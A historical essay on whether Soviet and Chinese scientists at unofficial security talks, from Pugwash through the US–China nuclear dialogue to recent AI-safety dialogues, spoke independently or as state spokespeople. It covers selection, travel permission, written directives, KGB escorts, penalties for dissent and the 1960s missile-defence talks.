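# Independent experts or official spokespeople: Soviet and Chinese participants in unofficial security talks, from Pugwash to AI safety

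## Who attends unofficial talks, and what independence means there

Unofficial security talks are meetings at which scientists, scholars and former officials from rival states discuss weapons and other dangers without negotiating for their governments. Western scientists have held such talks with Soviet and Chinese counterparts since 1957, at first about nuclear weapons and more recently about artificial intelligence as well. The Soviet and Chinese states decided which of their citizens could go. So when a Soviet or Chinese physicist described thinking in Moscow or Beijing, the foreign participants had to work out whether he was giving his own view or his government's.

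### Tracks and forums

Diplomats and scholars sort these contacts into tracks. Track 1 means official talks between governments. Track 2 means unofficial talks between academics, researchers and former officials. Track 1.5 means unofficial talks that serving officials or military officers also attend in a private capacity, so their words do not bind or represent their government or employer. Specialists often disagree about the boundaries, as Santoro and Gromoll (2020) note in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, a review of a long series of US–China talks in which both men took part.

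The label "Track 2" goes back to Joseph Montville, a US Foreign Service officer writing in the early 1980s. Paul Dibb introduced "track one and a half" to describe an unofficial workshop in Canberra in November 1994, where most participants were soldiers or officials. The political scientist Herman Joseph S. Kraft gives both origins in a 2000 article, which Ball and Kwa (2010) reprinted in *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region*.

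Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, defines track two more narrowly, as unofficial, problem-solving policy dialogue among people with some access to official policymakers. This excludes student exchanges and purely academic conferences. In "hard" track two, participants try to help governments reach an agreement, as in the secret Israeli–Palestinian talks at Oslo in the early 1990s. In "soft" track two, they exchange views so that each side understands the other better. Kaye acknowledges that requiring access makes her track two look much like what others call track one and a half.

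The rule that participants speak in a private capacity also has limits. At the start of each US–China meeting, the organisers announced that participants were speaking for themselves and that nobody should quote them by name. Santoro and Gromoll add that no one on either side took this as permission to say whatever they liked. Kraft reports that people in the field generally regard the private capacity of officials as a "polite fiction". The fiction is still useful, because governments can explore an idea with little risk and disown the conversation if it goes badly.

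The oldest forum is the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Nova Scotia village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. The US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) began meeting Soviet and then Chinese counterparts in the 1980s. The US–China nuclear dialogue that Santoro and Gromoll review was a Track 1.5 series held from 2004 to 2019, mostly twice a year, in Beijing and Hawaii. Its Chinese partners were two think tanks, one affiliated with the army and the other with the Foreign Ministry. On AI, the Brookings Institution in Washington holds a dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety have produced joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists.

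### Expert or spokesperson

Some observers have seen the Soviet and Chinese participants as independent experts, who form and state their own judgements even when these differ from their government's position. Others have seen them as official spokespeople, who deliver a position set by the state, whatever their formal titles.

Assessments of Pugwash differ. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that Soviet moderates depended on foreign contacts even for basic figures on the military balance, and that this information later helped them win policy debates under Mikhail Gorbachev. A Reagan administration official called the people who ran Pugwash "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Both judgements appear in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded several US–China dialogues. The official's suspicion had some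 basis, since according to the same report the KGB and the East German Stasi funded Western peace movements and placed agents in them.

A participant's employer is weak evidence of whether they spoke independently. Nearly everyone who came from either country was state-affiliated, meaning that a state or ruling party employed, funded, supervised or formally honoured them. The term covers both people who read out a ministry's text and people who quietly argued against it. It is more informative to ask how the state could shape what a given participant said. It could do so through five controls: selection, permission to travel, instruction, reporting back, and penalties.

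### The five controls

A state can control who attends unofficial talks. In November 2009 the Chinese committee of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), the region's main Track 2 body, presented its conditions for scholars from Taiwan to attend the general conference, including that they come from a pre-approved list, as Kraft records in a postscript to his article. This control can extend to foreigners. The Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks*, a chapter drawing on 2018 interviews with seventeen analysts at American institutes, reports that Chinese hosts needed central approval, including vetting of topics and foreign guests, before holding a dialogue in China. The Washington Post (2019) interpreted one official's remarks as a rare admission that Beijing threatens to withhold visas from its critics, and as a hint that it keeps a "whitelist" of American scholars.

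**Permission to travel.** Soviet scientists needed clearance to go abroad, and Chinese scholars need *shenpi*, an approval that their institution or a government office gives for each activity involving foreigners. Under the rules described in *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges* (Zhang 2022), an academic may spend up to five days visiting one country or ten days visiting three, and a delegation may have no more than six members. From 2020 universities also applied the procedure to online events, requiring fifteen days' notice to attend one and three months' notice to organise one. Zhang traces the limits on trips to Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption and waste, so those limits are poor evidence of a wish to silence scholars.

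Controls on AI specialists have tightened for a different reason. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported that border rules that took effect in September 2026 also allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator said the rules do not target ordinary travellers.

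Officials can tell a participant what to say or what to find out. In the first rounds of the nuclear dialogue, the Chinese side arrived with talking points, which are prepared statements of an official position that several speakers repeat. Some analysts in the Hoover chapter described Chinese visitors with barely disguised "shopping lists" of questions. Instructions can also be light. One of Founders Pledge's interviewees described "trial balloons", ideas that officials ask an unofficial participant to mention so that they can see how the other side reacts before raising them in formal talks.

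Jia Qingguo, a former dean of international relations at Peking University, has described how some Chinese institutions handle meetings with foreigners. At least two colleagues must attend, they must file a detailed record afterwards, and they may not meet the same foreigner more than twice a year. Zhang, who relays these examples, warns that they are anecdotes and that Jia was probably speaking of his own field. A scholar who knows that a colleague is listening and that a written record will follow has reason to be careful, even if nobody has told him what to say.

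**Penalties.** In December 2024 Gao Shanwen, chief economist of a state-owned securities firm and a frequent adviser to the government, told a forum in Washington that China's economy might have grown at less than half the official rate of about 5%. *Xi Muzzles Economist In Drive To Silence Criticism* (Wei, 2025) reports that Xi ordered an investigation and then had the authorities discipline Gao. The authorities also reportedly detained Zhu Hengpeng, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, in April 2024 over remarks in a private chat group (Taipei Times, 2024). Neither man was taking part in security talks, so the cases show what can happen to a prominent expert rather than what usually happens to a delegate. Other people still take such risks into account. In 2020 another Chinese economist, Chen Wenling, had already called for a "mistake-tolerance mechanism" covering what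 academics say abroad, which implies that they could be punished for such mistakes.

A participant can be subject to one of these controls and not another. A machine-learning researcher at a private company may need approval to travel yet have no instructions on what to say, because no ministry has a position on the technical question she will discuss. Zhang finds that Chinese universities worry about social scientists voicing opinions that stray from the official account, and chiefly about natural scientists leaking secret technology and data. A retired general may have no instructions at all and still avoid certain subjects because he knows the penalties. How freely participants speak depends as much on the topic as on the person. In the nuclear dialogue, delegates began to disagree openly with one another about strategy but continued to recite set positions on Taiwan.

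Selection is the hardest of the five for a foreigner to detect. If the organisers in Beijing invite only people who already agree with the government, the guests can all speak sincerely and without a script, and the visitors will still hear only one opinion.

### The autonomy dilemma

Even where no one applies these controls, an expert who wants to be useful to a government has reasons to hold back. Kraft called this the autonomy dilemma in his work on ASEAN-ISIS, a network of policy institutes in eight Southeast Asian countries that was designed to be close to the region's governments. From 1993 its representatives met the foreign ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) every year. Their recommendation also helped bring about the region's official security forum, and few unofficial bodies had as much access and influence.

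Kraft also saw that this closeness limited what the network could say. In 1997 some of the institutes drafted a statement criticising Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia, which was about to join ASEAN. Other members objected that this would breach the principle of non-interference in a neighbour's affairs. Several of the newer member institutes were themselves government agencies and, in Kraft's account, tended to behave like government representatives. The network never issued the statement, although some foreign ministers received copies. CSCAP faced a similar choice over China. Its founders had hoped that an unofficial body would be a safe place to talk about Taiwan, but China would join only if the subject never came up and Taiwan had no committee of its own. The other members agreed.

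It is hard for experts in unofficial talks to be both influential and independent, because both depend on their relationship with government. A minister reads an institute's memo because he trusts the people who wrote it, and often because his government helps to pay for them. If they criticise the government publicly, they risk losing both the trust and the money. Kraft compares this with what he calls Track 3, the meetings of activists and non-governmental organisations that developed in the region in the 1990s. Participants in those meetings could say what they liked about governments, but they had almost no audience able or willing to act on it.

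Giving up independence does not reliably bring more influence. Kraft expected that if Track 2 kept aligning itself with governments, it would eventually contribute fewer policy ideas and be left with the more passive job of supplying information and analysis. Jia similarly complains that China's tight rules on foreign contact leave scholars less able to give the government informed advice. But in a 2009 postscript, Kraft conceded that accommodation had worked in some respects, with the reports of some CSCAP study groups getting a prominent place at official meetings. Founders Pledge favors influence and advises donors against funding Track 2 dialogues that have no connection to policymaking.

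### Belief, policy and influence

People who argue about whether a participant was independent tend to conflate three questions: whether the participant believes what he or she says, whether it matches government policy, and whether the participant can affect that policy.

The answers can fall in almost any combination. Gao presumably believed what he said about growth, since he had little to gain by saying it. His claim contradicted the official figures, but officials often consulted him. A delegate who reads out a talking point on Taiwan states policy accurately, but his listeners learn nothing about his private opinion or whether anyone at home listens to him. Several Chinese experts in the nuclear dialogue said they favoured official talks while Beijing kept refusing them, and one remarked that Beijing "was not listening to us". A speaker who floats a trial balloon may not believe in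 the idea, and the government may not have adopted it, but it is worth hearing because of his link to officials.

It can be hard to tell what official policy is. Chinese planning documents of 2015 and 2020 promised simpler rules for exchanges with foreigners, but in the same years universities were adding new approvals. When Jia proposed in 2021 that the state loosen the rules, he was criticising current practice but agreeing with published policy, so a foreigner could reasonably have called him either a critic or a loyalist.

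The question that matters depends on what the listener wants. A scientist asking whether a method for detecting nuclear tests would work needs an honest technical opinion and can ignore the speaker's rank. An intelligence analyst trying to predict the government's next move may prefer a faithful spokesperson to a brilliant dissenter. Someone hoping to change the policy needs a speaker who can get a hearing at home.

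### Western participants

Western delegations also had ties to government. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Defense Department, paid almost all the costs of the US–China nuclear dialogue. The organisers consulted State and Defense Department officials beforehand about timing, substance and "US messaging priorities", and kept them informed of the proceedings. American officials attended regularly. The US government warned that it might withdraw its support if China would not move to official talks, and in 2019 the US side suspended the series. The same agency sponsored the research for Santoro and Gromoll's review, a possible source of bias in their conclusion that the dialogue was worth the money.

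Founders Pledge reports that in many Track 2 dialogues, both sides understand that the participants have instructions from their governments and will brief them afterwards. Good Authority, a political science commentary site, made a similar point about the Chinese scholar Zhu Feng, saying that any dealings he had with his government would be essentially the same as those American academics have with theirs. The United States has also restricted who can attend. Zhang cites visa cancellations during Donald Trump's first term and the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that made many Chinese scholars wary of American contacts.

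American and Chinese participants still differ in how much of what they say an outsider can check, and in what they risk by disagreeing with their government. Most of what the American delegates explained about nuclear policy had already appeared in published reviews and an open literature full of critics. China published almost nothing comparable, so the Americans had no public record to compare with what they heard. An American expert can also attack the administration's policy in public and expect the opposing party to value it. The Hoover chapter describes think tanks as "governments in waiting", whose staff take office when power changes hands, whereas experts in a one-party state have no alternative government to work for. The chapter says that American institutes are expected to turn down a funder who interferes with the findings, though it acknowledges that the press has exposed breaches.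 An American academic who holds no government post or security clearance can also accept an invitation to Beijing without asking the US government, and needs only a Chinese visa.

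## How the Soviet state chose and instructed its scientists

Soviet scientists travelled to Pugwash conferences with the consent of the Communist Party leadership and carried written orders. Joseph Rotblat, the British physicist who was Pugwash's first secretary-general, nevertheless described the participants as "representing nobody but ourselves". The historians Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, think the organisers knew this ideal was mostly unattainable but kept repeating it because it gave scientists from hostile countries a reason to meet and some basis for trust.

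Most of the detailed evidence on Soviet procedure covers 1955 to 1960, under Nikita Khrushchev. Fabian Lüscher (2020), in *Party, Peers, Publicity*, reconstructed the procedure from the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee and the personal papers of its members. The evidence for the Brezhnev and Gorbachev years is thinner.

### Controls on travel before Pugwash

The party already had a routine for scientific travel. In 1946 the international chemistry union invited the Soviet Academy of Sciences to nominate a vice-president. At least four lower levels of the bureaucracy endorsed the idea before the party's Central Committee agreed in July, according to *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain* (Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, 2024). The minister responsible for the chemical industry vouched for the candidate, Alexander Nesmeyanov, partly on the ground that Nesmeyanov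 knew no military production secrets. In 1948 a delegation of astronomers received "policy instructions" for a congress in Zurich, telling them to oppose any use of the meeting for "reactionary political purposes" and to press for Russian as an official language.

By then the Cold War had made approvals so slow that scientists almost always missed conference deadlines. Things changed quickly after Stalin died in March 1953. Nuclear physicists had gained access to the leadership through their work on the bomb, and used that access to lobby for foreign contacts. In August 1955 a large Soviet delegation, including men who had recently worked in strict secrecy, attended a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. When the Pugwash invitations came, the party was more willing to let scientists travel, but it kept the old controls.

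### Proposing and approving a delegation

Foreigners often initiated contact. In April 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell sent the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn a draft of what became the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the appeal that led to Pugwash. Skobeltsyn sent a cautiously positive reply that the party leadership had approved. He asked for a meeting to edit the text, but none took place, and no Soviet scientist signed the manifesto.

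That August, parliamentarians who favoured world government held a conference in London to discuss the manifesto. Ivan Bardin, a vice-president of the Academy, and Vasilii Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, initiated a Soviet delegation. The Presidium of the Central Committee, as the Politburo was then called, approved their list without objection, and four members of the Academy went. A diplomat therefore helped choose the scientists from the beginning. The Presidium also approved the four men who attended the first Pugwash conference in July 1957.

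Aleksandr Topchiev led that delegation and most that followed until his death in 1962. He was a chemist, a party member since 1932 and a former deputy minister for higher education. As chief scientific secretary of the Academy, he often served as the link between its governing board and the party leadership. His foreign colleagues were dealing with a senior official who had scientific training, and his rank meant that people in Moscow would read what he wrote.

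Scientists could propose meetings as well. In June 1958 Topchiev joined Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, and the minister in charge of nuclear weapons in asking Khrushchev to allow unofficial talks with American scientists in Moscow. The American physicist Leo Szilard had suggested the idea. The party leadership agreed that month, but the talks did not take place until 1960. In October 1959 Topchiev suggested holding a full Pugwash conference in Moscow, telling the Central Committee that it would be "politically advantageous for us". He may have wanted the conference for its propaganda value, or he may have used that argument to get it approved.

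For the Moscow meeting in late 1960, the state chose men of great scientific reputation, including the physicist Petr Kapitsa and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. The Western organisers struggled to match them. In *Patronage Impossible*, Carola Sachse (2020) quotes the organisers' notes on the kind of Americans they wanted, people "favourable to Pugwash ideas and well in with government as well".

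### Written directives

Before each conference, the Academy's board gave the delegates directives that followed party policy. Those for the second Pugwash conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in spring 1958, were twelve pages long. The main task was to "mobilize scientists to fight for the ban of atomic and hydrogen weapons" and for an end to testing. Delegates were to open with a statement that described the world situation and then put forward the government's proposals as their own. They were also to mention the recent Soviet satellites, a reminder that Soviet rockets could reach America.

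The instructions also covered scientific claims. Delegates were to say that fissionable material for peaceful purposes did not by itself threaten health or the environment, and to link the dangers of radiation only to weapons. Soviet research on low doses had only just begun, so the party was prescribing an answer to an open question. Experts may speak more freely on technical subjects when the state has no stake in the answer, but here the Soviet government wanted to protect its nuclear power programme.

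Later directives followed the diplomatic agenda closely. At Kitzbühel, Austria, in September 1958, Soviet delegates had instructions to get the conference to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East and to advertise the achievements of Soviet science. At Baden, near Vienna, in 1959, they were to insist on a complete end to nuclear tests and rebut Western objections that inspectors might miss explosions underground or at high altitude. Rotblat remembered the discussions at Baden as "very heated". Soviet delegates who argued about detection there were partly following instructions from Moscow, even if they sincerely believed what they said.

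Petrova (2025), in *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве* ("The 1960 Pugwash Conference in Moscow"), finds that the Soviet delegates at the Moscow meeting again promoted positions that fully matched the guidelines they had received, including general and complete disarmament. The government also hoped that the foreign guests, many of them influential at home, would return and describe the Soviet Union as peaceful.

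Delegates had to be careful on subjects that no directive covered. In October 1956, Topchiev visited Russell in Wales two days after the Hungarian uprising began, and Russell asked what he thought of it. According to his own notes of the conversation, Topchiev replied that he could hardly give a correct account because he had no Soviet newspapers to hand and the English ones contradicted each other.

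### The escort and the report

The fourth Soviet participant at the first conference was Vladimir Pavlichenko, who was officially Topchiev's translator and aide but was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB. He also attended the Lac Beauport conference and a small crisis meeting in London in September 1960. Sachse finds that the Americans at the London meeting were less afraid of their Soviet colleagues and the KGB's observers than of being accused of communist sympathies at home. Pavlichenko's presence would still have mattered to the other Soviet delegates, since anything they said in front of him could reach the security service by a second route.

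After a conference, the delegation reported to the Academy's board, and some of its findings went on to the party leadership. Topchiev reported on the first meeting about a month after he got home. He mentioned fierce political disagreements, especially with the Americans, but did not go into them, and he stressed that scientists from different systems could find "a common language". Mentioning the disagreements assured his superiors that he had conceded nothing, while stressing the common language gave them a reason to let him go again.

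Topchiev made a bolder claim in his report on the Kitzbühel conference. He had opened the conference by reading out a telegram from Khrushchev, and some Western scientists took this as proof that the Soviet delegates merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev claimed that his delegation had persuaded them to see the telegram as evidence of Soviet scientists' influence on the government. Nobody else's account confirms that they were persuaded. The story suited him because he could use it to tell the Academy that scientists could influence the state as well as serve it.

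The Soviet delegation's report on the Moscow conference differed sharply from Pugwash's official statement, which called the discussions "cordial and constructive". The delegation told its superiors that the Americans had picked quarrels from the start, and named the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty as repeatedly at fault. Lüscher connects such reports to what the historian Stephen Kotkin called "speaking Bolshevik", the use of approved language to show loyalty. An author who needed permission for his next trip had reason to exaggerate both his own firmness and the other side's hostility. Historians who use these reports to show that delegates kept to the official line have to consider that delegates would have claimed this whether or not it was true.

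Topchiev also decided how to present foreign ideas. In 1959 he forwarded a paper by Szilard that proposed stabilising the arms race through mutual deterrence, which contradicted the Soviet demand for complete disarmament. He told the Central Committee that Szilard wanted a "cynical price list" of cities for each side to destroy. He advised against publishing the paper in the Soviet press, because the editors would have to attack it and that would damage relations with a useful contact. Handling the paper this way let the leadership see it while protecting both Topchiev and Szilard.

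Participants also had duties at home. On 2 August 1957 the Central Committee, at the suggestion of Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, ordered a press campaign about the first conference. Within two weeks the organisers had collected 198 scientists' signatures on a statement supporting the latest Soviet proposal on nuclear testing. Topchiev and Skobeltsyn then published almost identical articles on the same day in *Pravda* and *Izvestiia*. In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow, where the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov said he was happy that the government and the scientists held the same view of nuclear weapons.

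The system had one large gap, because directives were hard to enforce at meals, on walks or in private rooms. The archives show what the party wanted from its delegates and what the delegates claimed to have done, but little evidence survives of what people said in these settings, so Lüscher finds it difficult to judge how well the party's control worked.

### After Khrushchev

Topchiev's successors had somewhat more freedom. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist, took over the Soviet group in 1964, and in Lüscher's account its members increasingly found ways to set their own agendas. But they still had to justify themselves. In September 1972, under Leonid Brezhnev, Millionshchikov drafted a report for the Academy's board on fifteen years of Pugwash. Matthew Evangelista, who found the report in the Academy's archive, describes it as an attempt to secure the government's continuing support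 in his introduction to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019).

Party control was also tight in Czechoslovakia. Evangelista concludes from Doubravka Olšáková's research that Soviet and party control ruled out independent participation by Czechoslovak scientists, but Paul Rubinson (2020), in *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"*, cites her research as showing that they found some room for manoeuvre. Both could be right if the scientists could choose their contacts and wording but not the position they defended. The Czechoslovak group also answered to Moscow as well as to its own party, since that party followed Soviet policy.

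### The Senate's case against Pugwash

American anti-communists argued that Soviet delegates were instruments of the state long before historians could see the directives. In May 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated communist influence in the United States, released a 139-page staff analysis of Pugwash. Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut was the report's chief promoter. The Federation of American Scientists (1961) printed all fifteen of the report's conclusions in its newsletter.

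The staff objected to Russell's hostility to American policy, to the involvement of the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a leading French communist, and to the funding from Cyrus Eaton, an American industrialist friendly to Khrushchev. Their central claim was that the Soviet delegates were "high-ranking, disciplined representatives" of the party and the military establishment, with far more political experience than the Americans, who came only as individuals. They said the Soviet government had approved the conferences and the Academy, which was under party discipline, had picked the delegates.

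The staff also alleged that the Soviet side had tried to impose on the American participants an international discipline that outranked their duty to their own government, and that the tenor of the meetings weakened their will to resist Soviet aggression. The staff concluded that the Americans did not clearly understand how the Academy and its members were related to the party.

Rubinson says the staff drew their evidence from favourable coverage of Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. This evidence was weak, but the archives have since confirmed much of what the staff said about how the Soviet state selected and disciplined its scientists. The staff understated their case on this point, since their fifteen conclusions mention neither written directives nor a KGB escort.

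The claims about the Americans have held up less well. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attended the Moscow conference and reported directly to the State Department afterwards. He became President Kennedy's science adviser, and later said that his Soviet contacts had been very important to his work for a test ban. The staff conceded that their charge about enforced unanimity might not apply to the Moscow meeting. They also complained of a "veil of secrecy", but much of the secrecy was the Americans' idea. In September 1960 Wiesner had asked for as little publicity as possible because he hoped to win the US government's support.

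The Soviet response to that request suggests that Pugwash was more than a propaganda exercise. Topchiev had tried to reassure the Americans by telling them how highly Moscow thought of Pugwash, but this alarmed them further. He and Pavlichenko eventually accepted private meetings and strict limits on press statements. In Moscow they helped to keep Eaton quiet, even though he had just received the Lenin Peace Prize. According to Sachse, they were willing to give up some favourable publicity because they wanted to reach decision-makers in Washington.

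Pugwash's defenders did not always address the accusation. In June 1961 Eaton wrote to Russell and others about a television appearance in which Dodd had called the Soviet scientists tools of an international conspiracy. According to the summary of the letter in BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's archive (*Record Detail for 117528*), Eaton cited photographs of the "brilliant Soviet scientists" in *Life* magazine as a reason to reject the charge. Their brilliance did not show that they were free of government orders. The Soviet geophysicist Evgenii Fedorov complained in *Izvestiia* that the American press had presented the Moscow conference as a "sly maneuver" by his government, but an article in a state newspaper could hardly disprove that.

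*Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), a follow-up review by the subcommittee's staff, covered the conferences and Soviet attempts to influence them up to October of that year. By then the State Department also had complaints. In September, a working group at a conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, had unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, and Pugwash's leaders said so in a press release. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, called the conference "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies".

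Bentley Glass, a biologist among the American participants, denied that the Russians had twisted American opinion and said the department was overestimating support for the plan at home. Bernard Feld, the physicist who led the American group, told Thompson that an occasional Soviet propaganda success was "a small price to pay" for serious discussion with influential scientists from Eastern Europe. Other participants took the complaint more seriously. The physicist Alvin Weinberg reminded Feld that at one conference the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully presented their viewpoint and insisted on their wording".

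Glass's answer was the strongest on the facts, because many Americans did dislike the plan, and a statement can suit Moscow without having been written there. Feld's reply conceded the propaganda and argued about how much harm it did. Neither man claimed that the Soviet delegates were independent. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, similarly find that wider Soviet efforts to influence Western debates on peace and arms control are well documented, but that their effect on policy is still far from clear.

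### Georgi Arbatov and his institute

Georgi Arbatov is harder to classify than Topchiev. In 1967 he became the first director of the Academy's institute for United States studies, which later added Canada to its name. He advised Brezhnev, wrote speeches for him and sat on the Central Committee. He was also one of the Soviet officials best known to Americans and regularly defended his government's policies to their journalists and academics.

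His two jobs depended on each other. The leadership valued his understanding of Americans, who wanted to meet him because the leadership listened to him. He was a real expert who often acted as an official spokesperson, and visitors to the institute could not easily tell in which role he was speaking. When he defended Soviet missiles, he might have been giving his own judgement, protecting his access, or carrying out an assignment.

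In his 1992 memoir, *The System*, Arbatov says he argued for moderation and reform from inside. But he published it after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when he had good reason to remember his dissent more clearly than his compliance. Better evidence comes from 1990, when he attacked the size of the military budget in print and quarrelled publicly with Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the former chief of the general staff, who was powerful and could answer back. Gorbachev had already made such arguments much safer, however, so the quarrel reveals little about what Arbatov thought in 1980.

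### Sakharov and the penalty for dissent

Andrei Sakharov's case showed what could happen to a scientist who disagreed openly. He had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and few Soviet scientists had received higher honours. From the late 1960s he openly criticised the government, first on nuclear policy and then on human rights. In August 1973 *Pravda* printed a letter in which forty members of the Academy condemned his statements. The signatories included Skobeltsyn, who had attended the first Pugwash conference, and Semenov, who had opened the Moscow rally of 1957. The party had been collecting scientists' signatures for its campaigns since at least 1957, so a signature is poor evidence of what the signatory believed. Kapitsa's refusal to sign is better evidence of his views, because it carried a risk.

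Sakharov wrote to the Pugwash conferences in 1975 and 1982. *Two Letters to the Pugwash* (2026), a conference paper on the letters, quotes his complaint that Soviet delegates behaved as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine" rather than as independent scientists. He thought this made Pugwash less useful in dealing with threats to world security. He also wanted Pugwash to judge both superpowers by the same standards and to defend persecuted scientists. He wrote the second letter for an anniversary meeting in Canada, but it never reached the meeting and arrived in the West months later.

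His description is evidence that the state still controlled its scientists in Brezhnev's last year. He knew the Academy and many of its leading members well, but the authorities had never allowed him to travel abroad, so he was judging the delegates' conduct at foreign conferences without having seen it. His own treatment may also have made him judge colleagues who had kept their privileges more harshly.

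In January 1980, after Sakharov condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities sent him without trial into internal exile in Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. The next month, the US National Academy of Sciences responded by suspending its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy for six months, but it let individual scientists decide whether to take part in other exchanges. Its arms control committee, CISAC, began meeting with Soviet scientists in 1981, while Sakharov was still in Gorky. Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986, and he first travelled abroad in November 1988.

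### Termites and barking dogs

Metta Spencer, a Canadian sociologist and peace activist, interviewed many Russians who had wanted their country to change. In her book *The Russian Quest for Peace and Democracy*, she distinguishes two approaches. "Termites" kept their posts and tried to change policy from within the system. "Barking dogs" were dissidents who criticized the system publicly and accepted the consequences.

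Sakharov fits the second description from the late 1960s onwards, but he had first tried working from inside. According to Lüscher, an initiative Sakharov made while still a weapons scientist in good standing contributed to the Soviet halt in nuclear tests of March 1958. Khrushchev ended the halt six months later. Sakharov's case suggests that the labels describe what someone was doing at a given time more than what type of person they were, and that some dissidents had learned the limits of working from inside.

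Arbatov was plausibly a termite, but he is a much less certain example. The label depends on his motives, and until the late 1980s his public statements were much like those of a loyal official. A termite had to sound loyal, because if foreigners could recognise him, the KGB soon would too. Listeners could identify a barking dog by the risk he took, but to identify a termite they needed other evidence, such as a private remark that later proved accurate or a record of his advice to the leadership.

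A Soviet expert who stayed within the system might gain influence over policy. Evangelista told Spencer in 1994, according to her notes of the conversation (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*), that civilians had trouble reaching the top Soviet leaders before about 1989, but that any idea those leaders took up would be carried out. After the party lost its monopoly, Gorbachev faced other pressures, and civilian advisers found it harder to have that kind of influence. The concentration of power that kept a Soviet expert cautious in public could thus make his private advice unusually effective, provided he kept his access. Sakharov had given up that access, so he was free to describe the delegates as functionaries.

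## How ideas from the talks reached Soviet leaders

Between 1964 and 1987 the Soviet leadership three times adopted a position that its scientists had discussed at length with Americans in unofficial talks. It accepted strict limits on missile defences, decided not to copy Ronald Reagan's plan for defences in space, and let American seismologists set up instruments near its main nuclear test site. There are good records of what people said at some of the meetings, but very few of what Soviet leaders heard afterwards. Evangelista told Spencer in 1994 that there was less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. Most of the evidence for the 1980s comes from scientists who took part, and they had reason to remember their own role as important.

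### Missile defence, 1964–1972

By January 1964 the Soviet Union was building anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming nuclear warheads, around Moscow. American scientists had come to think that such defences would make both countries less safe. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a 2022 case study by Rani, identifies two strands of their argument. If one country can shoot down some of its rival's missiles, the rival's cheapest response is to build enough extra missiles to overwhelm the interceptors. Defences also give each side a motive to fire first in a crisis, because its interceptors would then face only the missiles that survived its attack.

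Jack Ruina, an American electrical engineer who had advised his government on defence, proposed a ban on anti-ballistic missiles to Soviet delegates in 1964, and they rejected it at first. Millionshchikov, the new head of the Soviet Pugwash group, later admitted that his side had not thought the proposal worth analysing. They assumed that nobody could ban defensive weapons while leaving offensive ones alone. He said the destruction of the Second World War was still so vivid that they could not have put such an idea to the Soviet public, "let alone to ourselves".

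The same idea reached Moscow through diplomats. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin over lunch that both countries could give up large ABM systems, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin 2021) quotes Dobrynin's account. Soviet leaders could therefore have learned of the argument without scientists. But scientists could add a reason to believe it, since a Soviet physicist might trust an American colleague's calculations more than an American official's offer.

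Rani finds strong evidence that this kind of persuasion happened. According to two Americans who met him before and after, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings.

The Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, a smaller forum that grew out of Pugwash, held some of the later meetings. Paul Doty chaired the American side and Millionshchikov the Soviet side. The group met in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. The American minutes, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, give an unusually full account of the argument and of how cautiously the Soviet participants handled it.

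Both governments took an interest in the meeting beforehand. When Millionshchikov agreed to it, the White House's National Security Council staff (1967) called this "at least, a sign of interest" but suspected "a fishing expedition" ahead of official talks. American participants discussed the trip with government officials on 5 December. Nearly all the group thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviet government into official talks, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, was one of the American participants.

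Ten Soviet participants sat at the table, including Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer, lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production. Nine more people sat at the back and said nothing. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies among them a first deputy defence minister, a colonel general from the General Staff, another deputy head of the Military-Industrial Commission, a Foreign Ministry official and a KGB colonel. Because several parts of the Soviet state had sent someone to listen, the American argument could reach Soviet leaders without Millionshchikov.

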